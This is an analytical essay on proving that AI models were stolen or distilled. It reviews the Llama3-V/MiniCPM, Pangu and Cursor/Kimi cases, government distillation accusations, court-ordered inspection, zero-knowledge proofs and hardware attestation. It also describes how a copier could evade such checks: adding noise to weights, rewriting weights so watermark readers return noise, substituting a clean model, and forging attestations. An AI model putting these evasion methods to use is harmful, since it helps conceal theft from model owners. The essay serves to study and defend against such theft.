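In May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user pzc163 accused the team of copying a MiniCPM model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The code was the same apart from formatting and variable names. In the same thread, the MiniCPM developers reported that Llama3-V's weight file ran in their software after they renamed its parameters.

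MiniCPM's developers also had something close to a trigger set, although they hadn't planned it as one. MiniCPM could read an ancient Chinese script found on bamboo strips because they had trained it on images they had not published. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), they had spent months scanning and annotating the characters. On about 1,000 of these images, MiniCPM and Llama3-V gave the same answer 87% of the time, while other pairs of models built on Llama 3 never agreed.

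Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong, so both were right on about 752. Their answers matched on 870 images, so they must have given the same wrong answer on about 118. Independent models can agree on a correct reading because it is correct, but 118 identical mistakes are much harder to explain if the models are independent.

The developers could have run this test through an API. The result also suggests copied weights rather than extraction, because someone training a new model on MiniCPM's answers would have needed pictures of bamboo characters to send to MiniCPM.

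BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a weaker source, reports that a direct comparison of the two models' weights found differences that looked like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014, as if somebody had added noise to disguise a copy. When the MiniCPM developers tested a noisy version of their own model, it scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo characters.

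Noise that small would hardly affect a parameter watermark. In the layer that Uchida and colleagues marked, averaging 64 filters divides the noise by 8, and a key row of 576 standard normal entries multiplies it by about 24. A projection would typically move by

0.0014 × 24 / 8 ≈ 0.004,

and even a weakly written bit with a projection of 0.19 is 45 times further from zero than that. The MiniCPM developers made their case without such a mark. The two students soon apologised. In South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, they admit that their architecture is "very similar", which is a narrower admission than copying the weights.

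Access to the weights didn't settle the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. In July 2025, an anonymous author calling themselves HonestAGI posted an analysis comparing the model with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters. HonestAGI also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying it had developed and trained Pangu independently, without building on another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder notes that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

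The copyright notice shows that Huawei reused code, but Huawei could still have trained the weights from scratch. The correlation is hard to judge without knowing how high it gets between unrelated models. For example, if the spread of the weights in four successive layers is 1, 2, 3, 4 in one network and 1, 2, 3, 5 in an independent one, the correlation is 0.98.

A random secret key avoids this problem, because the chance of a match doesn't depend on what unrelated models have in common. If Alibaba had marked Qwen with a dated key, a 90% match in Pangu would have been nearly conclusive. A failure to match would have been weaker evidence against copying, because Pangu has 72 billion parameters to Qwen's 14 billion and the key might not have fitted its layers.

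### A suspect behind a service

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that customers used through Cursor's own product. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and that this base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) adds that Kimi employees had also investigated the model.

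Willison (2026) reproduces Kimi's statement that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership", so this wasn't theft. The case shows that outsiders can discover where a hosted model came from without seeing its weights. But they relied on leftover references, which a careful thief would remove, and on a company willing to confirm what they found.

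A hosted service can also look like a copy when no copy exists. *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor*, a September 2026 report from the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, describes Anthropic's claim that Chinese competitors secretly used its models, instead of their own, to answer some user requests. Almost any query test would identify such a service as Claude. If Anthropic then obtained the weights of the competitor's own model, it might find no trace of Claude in them, because the service had used Claude itself to answer those requests.

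### Accusations of distillation

The most prominent official accusation comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI, three US agencies that published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* on September 8, 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They list the models that each company allegedly used and the skills it sought.

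The advisory alleges that the companies gained access to the models by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them, and that they used proxies known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also mentions single accounts used from many addresses, and prompts that asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

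A provider can see much of this in its own logs, without access to the suspect's model. It can tell from the logs that somebody collected answers, but not that a particular company trained a particular model on them. A watermark that survives extraction could help establish that link. The agencies' accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the most detailed in the advisory, mention no watermark and no test of the finished models.

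The dates in the account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies say the company gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that it released R1 in early 2025. But the list of models it allegedly used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. The original R1 came out too early to have drawn on either model, though later versions of V3 could have.

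Companies have made similar accusations in varying detail. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged a campaign of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 400 times the number of texts from which a student model picked up the WoE watermark, so the data would have been large enough to carry a mark of that kind, unless other training data diluted it. Anthropic's own text watermark is very unlikely to have played a part, because Chang and colleagues report it only for Claude models released since August 2026.

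Other accusers have offered less evidence. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence for the link. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers had already objected in July that American claims about Kimi K3 lacked such evidence. Accusations have also come from China. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) describes an open letter in which the head of JoyIn, a Chinese robotics startup, accuses OpenAI of distilling JoyIn's systems and announces a lawsuit.

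*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that in July talks with US officials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A watermark could therefore prove where training data came from without settling whether the distillation was legal.

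Reuters found some of the clearest evidence of copying in the developers' own publications, which describe how they trained their models, so no detection method was needed. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

### Thefts that nobody reports

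We cannot tell from these cases how common model theft is. They came to light because somebody published the weights, left a name in the software, sent conspicuous traffic or wrote a paper. Nobody knows how many thieves have done none of these things and gone unreported.

The cases also don't show how reliable a test is. Measuring that requires running the test on many models whose origin is known, including some that weren't copied. Even four correct accusations in a row would be weak evidence of reliability, because a method that was right only half the time would get all four right about 6% of the time. It isn't clear whether the accusation in the Pangu dispute was correct.

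### A query test first, then the weights

The strongest reply to the access objection is that owners don't need the weights at the start. They can query a service until they have grounds to suspect copying, then seek access to the weights to confirm it. Fan, Ng and Chan proposed this two-step approach in 2019, in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*. In their most complete scheme, the owner trains a network with both a trigger set, which lets the owner collect evidence through an API, and a passport, which provides the stronger test once the owner has the weights.

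The passport is a secret input that sets the scale factors of certain layers, and the owner can encode a signature in whether each factor is positive or negative. The owner also trains the network to work with ordinary scale factors, so customers never need the passport. To test a suspect model, the owner puts the passport into the network and checks both the signature and the accuracy. The captioning scheme of Lim and colleagues is similar, with trigger images for checks through the API and a signature in the hidden state.

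An owner could also begin with a fingerprint. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, describe fingerprints made of test inputs near a model's decision boundary. A pirated copy tends to answer these inputs as the original does, while an independently trained model does not.

The first test doesn't have to be as accurate as the final verdict. Suppose an owner checks 1,000 services, of which 10 run stolen copies, with a test that catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent models. It flags 9 copies and about 10 innocent services, so an accusation based on this test alone would be wrong more than half the time. If the owner then reads a 256-bit mark from all 19 and requires a 90% match, the risk of a false match is close to zero. The 10 innocent developers still have to open their files, which is a real burden on them.

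The second test can't make up for a failure in the first. If a thief blocks suspicious inputs or trains away the trigger responses, the owner may never have a reason to look for the parameter watermark, even if it is still intact.

The two-stage plan also addresses only half of the 2023 claim. If the suspect trained a new model on the owner's answers, a good output mark may raise suspicion, but the inspection will usually find no parameter watermark because retraining doesn't reproduce it. Its absence therefore doesn't prove the suspect innocent. It helps to decide before the test which kind of theft the second stage is meant to confirm.

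### Inspection by court order

In a US federal lawsuit, the owner has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a positive query test could supply some of them. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then lets the owner request files in the defendant's possession, custody or control. A court can allow only outside experts to examine the defendant's weights and the owner's key, so neither party has to show them to the other. If a separate company hosts the model, as Fireworks did for Cursor, the owner may be able to subpoena that company instead.

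An ordinary computer can read the mark with a key like Uchida's in well under a second, but the legal proceedings to gain access to the weights can take months or years. A US order may also be hard to enforce against a company whose servers and staff are in China.

The suspect company may also give the court a clean model while serving the stolen copy to its customers. The owner's best protection is to record the service's answers before the suspect knows about the dispute, preferably through a neutral party, and then compare them with the submitted model's answers to the same inputs.

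For a simple classifier, this works well. The ordinary networks that Poursiami and colleagues extracted from digit classifiers agreed with the originals 98.5% of the time. If a suspect tried to substitute a retrained model with that level of agreement, the chance that it would match all of 1,000 recorded answers is

0.985¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000003.

Language models are harder to check because they often sample their words at random and a service may update its model without notice. An expert would have to compare probabilities over many answers, or ask for the exact model version and random settings that produced them.

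A suspect can disguise the stolen file before handing it over by rewriting the weights in a way that doesn't change the model's answers. No set of recorded answers can expose this substitution, because every answer still matches. The published procedure for reading the watermark, however, returns noise. An expert with both the owner's file and the suspect's can try to match the units and undo the rewrite, so a court order should give the expert access to the weights themselves and not only to the output of a fixed watermark test.

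Courts can punish parties who destroy or falsify evidence, which gives a suspect a reason not to do so. Some courts can also act before the suspect learns of the case. An English court, for example, can grant a search order.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. To use one for watermarks, a suspect could first publish a commitment, a cryptographic digest of the weights combined with a random number. The digest reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the suspect can't later exchange them for others without changing it. The suspect then proves a statement of this form:

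"I know weights that produce this digest, and the secret-key test on them matches at least 230 of 256 bits."

The proof system translates the test into equations over whole numbers, so the weights must first be rounded to a fixed number of digits. A valid proof shows that the suspect knows values that satisfy every equation. The verifier can check the proof without seeing those values.

ZKROWNN, which Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues presented in 2023, lets an owner prove that a published model contains their watermark without revealing the watermark key. In an ordinary test, the owner has to reveal the key to convince anybody else, and a thief can then use it to remove the mark. A third party can check a ZKROWNN proof in less than a second, with as little as a few kilobytes of communication. The experiments used small image classifiers.

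The owner has to run the watermark test on the suspect's weights to make the proof, so ZKROWNN helps only an owner who already has access to them. It doesn't provide a way to get weights that a company keeps on its own server.

The suspect has to make this proof, and an unwilling suspect can commit to a clean model while serving the stolen one. To prevent this, the service would also have to prove that the committed weights produced its answers. *zkLLM* (2024) describes such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one complete run of the model takes up to 15 minutes, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes.

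A service can't spend 15 minutes on every request, but an auditor could pick a random sample of past answers and demand proofs for those. If the service had used a different model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Making the 300 proofs one after another would take up to 75 hours. The service must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

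Even this doesn't catch a suspect who commits to a scrambled version of the stolen model and serves that version to customers. The proofs about the answers are then valid, and the watermark test finds no mark even when run correctly. The owner can't examine the units and realign them, because the proof hides the weights. The proven computation would have to include the realignment. That would take more computing power and require the designers to anticipate the suspect's changes.

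### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor calculates a digest of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed result is called an attestation. The person checking it sends a fresh random number for the processor to include, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation.

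For a watermark test, both sides could agree on a program that loads the model, reads the mark and reports only the number of matching bits. The same program would answer customers' queries, and the attestation would cover a digest of the weights it loaded. The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area to ensure that the answers come from that program.

Hardware protection takes far less computing time than a cryptographic proof. Zhu and colleagues measured language models on Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024 and found that the protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and barely slowed large models. The agreed program can therefore do more than run a fixed test. It could also load the owner's original weights, match the units of the two models and undo a rewrite before it reads the mark, without showing either party the other's file.

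An unwilling suspect can still attest to a clean model on one machine and serve the stolen one from another. The owner has to require attestation for every connection, including those of ordinary customers, or at least test through accounts the suspect can't recognise.

The suspect also owns the machines and could attack them physically. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack recovered attestation keys from recent server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to the memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running.

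Attestation suits a company that has agreed to it in advance. An owner who licenses a model could make attested hosting a condition of the licence, so a customer who stopped providing attestations would be in breach of contract whatever the watermark showed. A thief has signed no licence, so the owner cannot compel them to provide an attestation without a court order.
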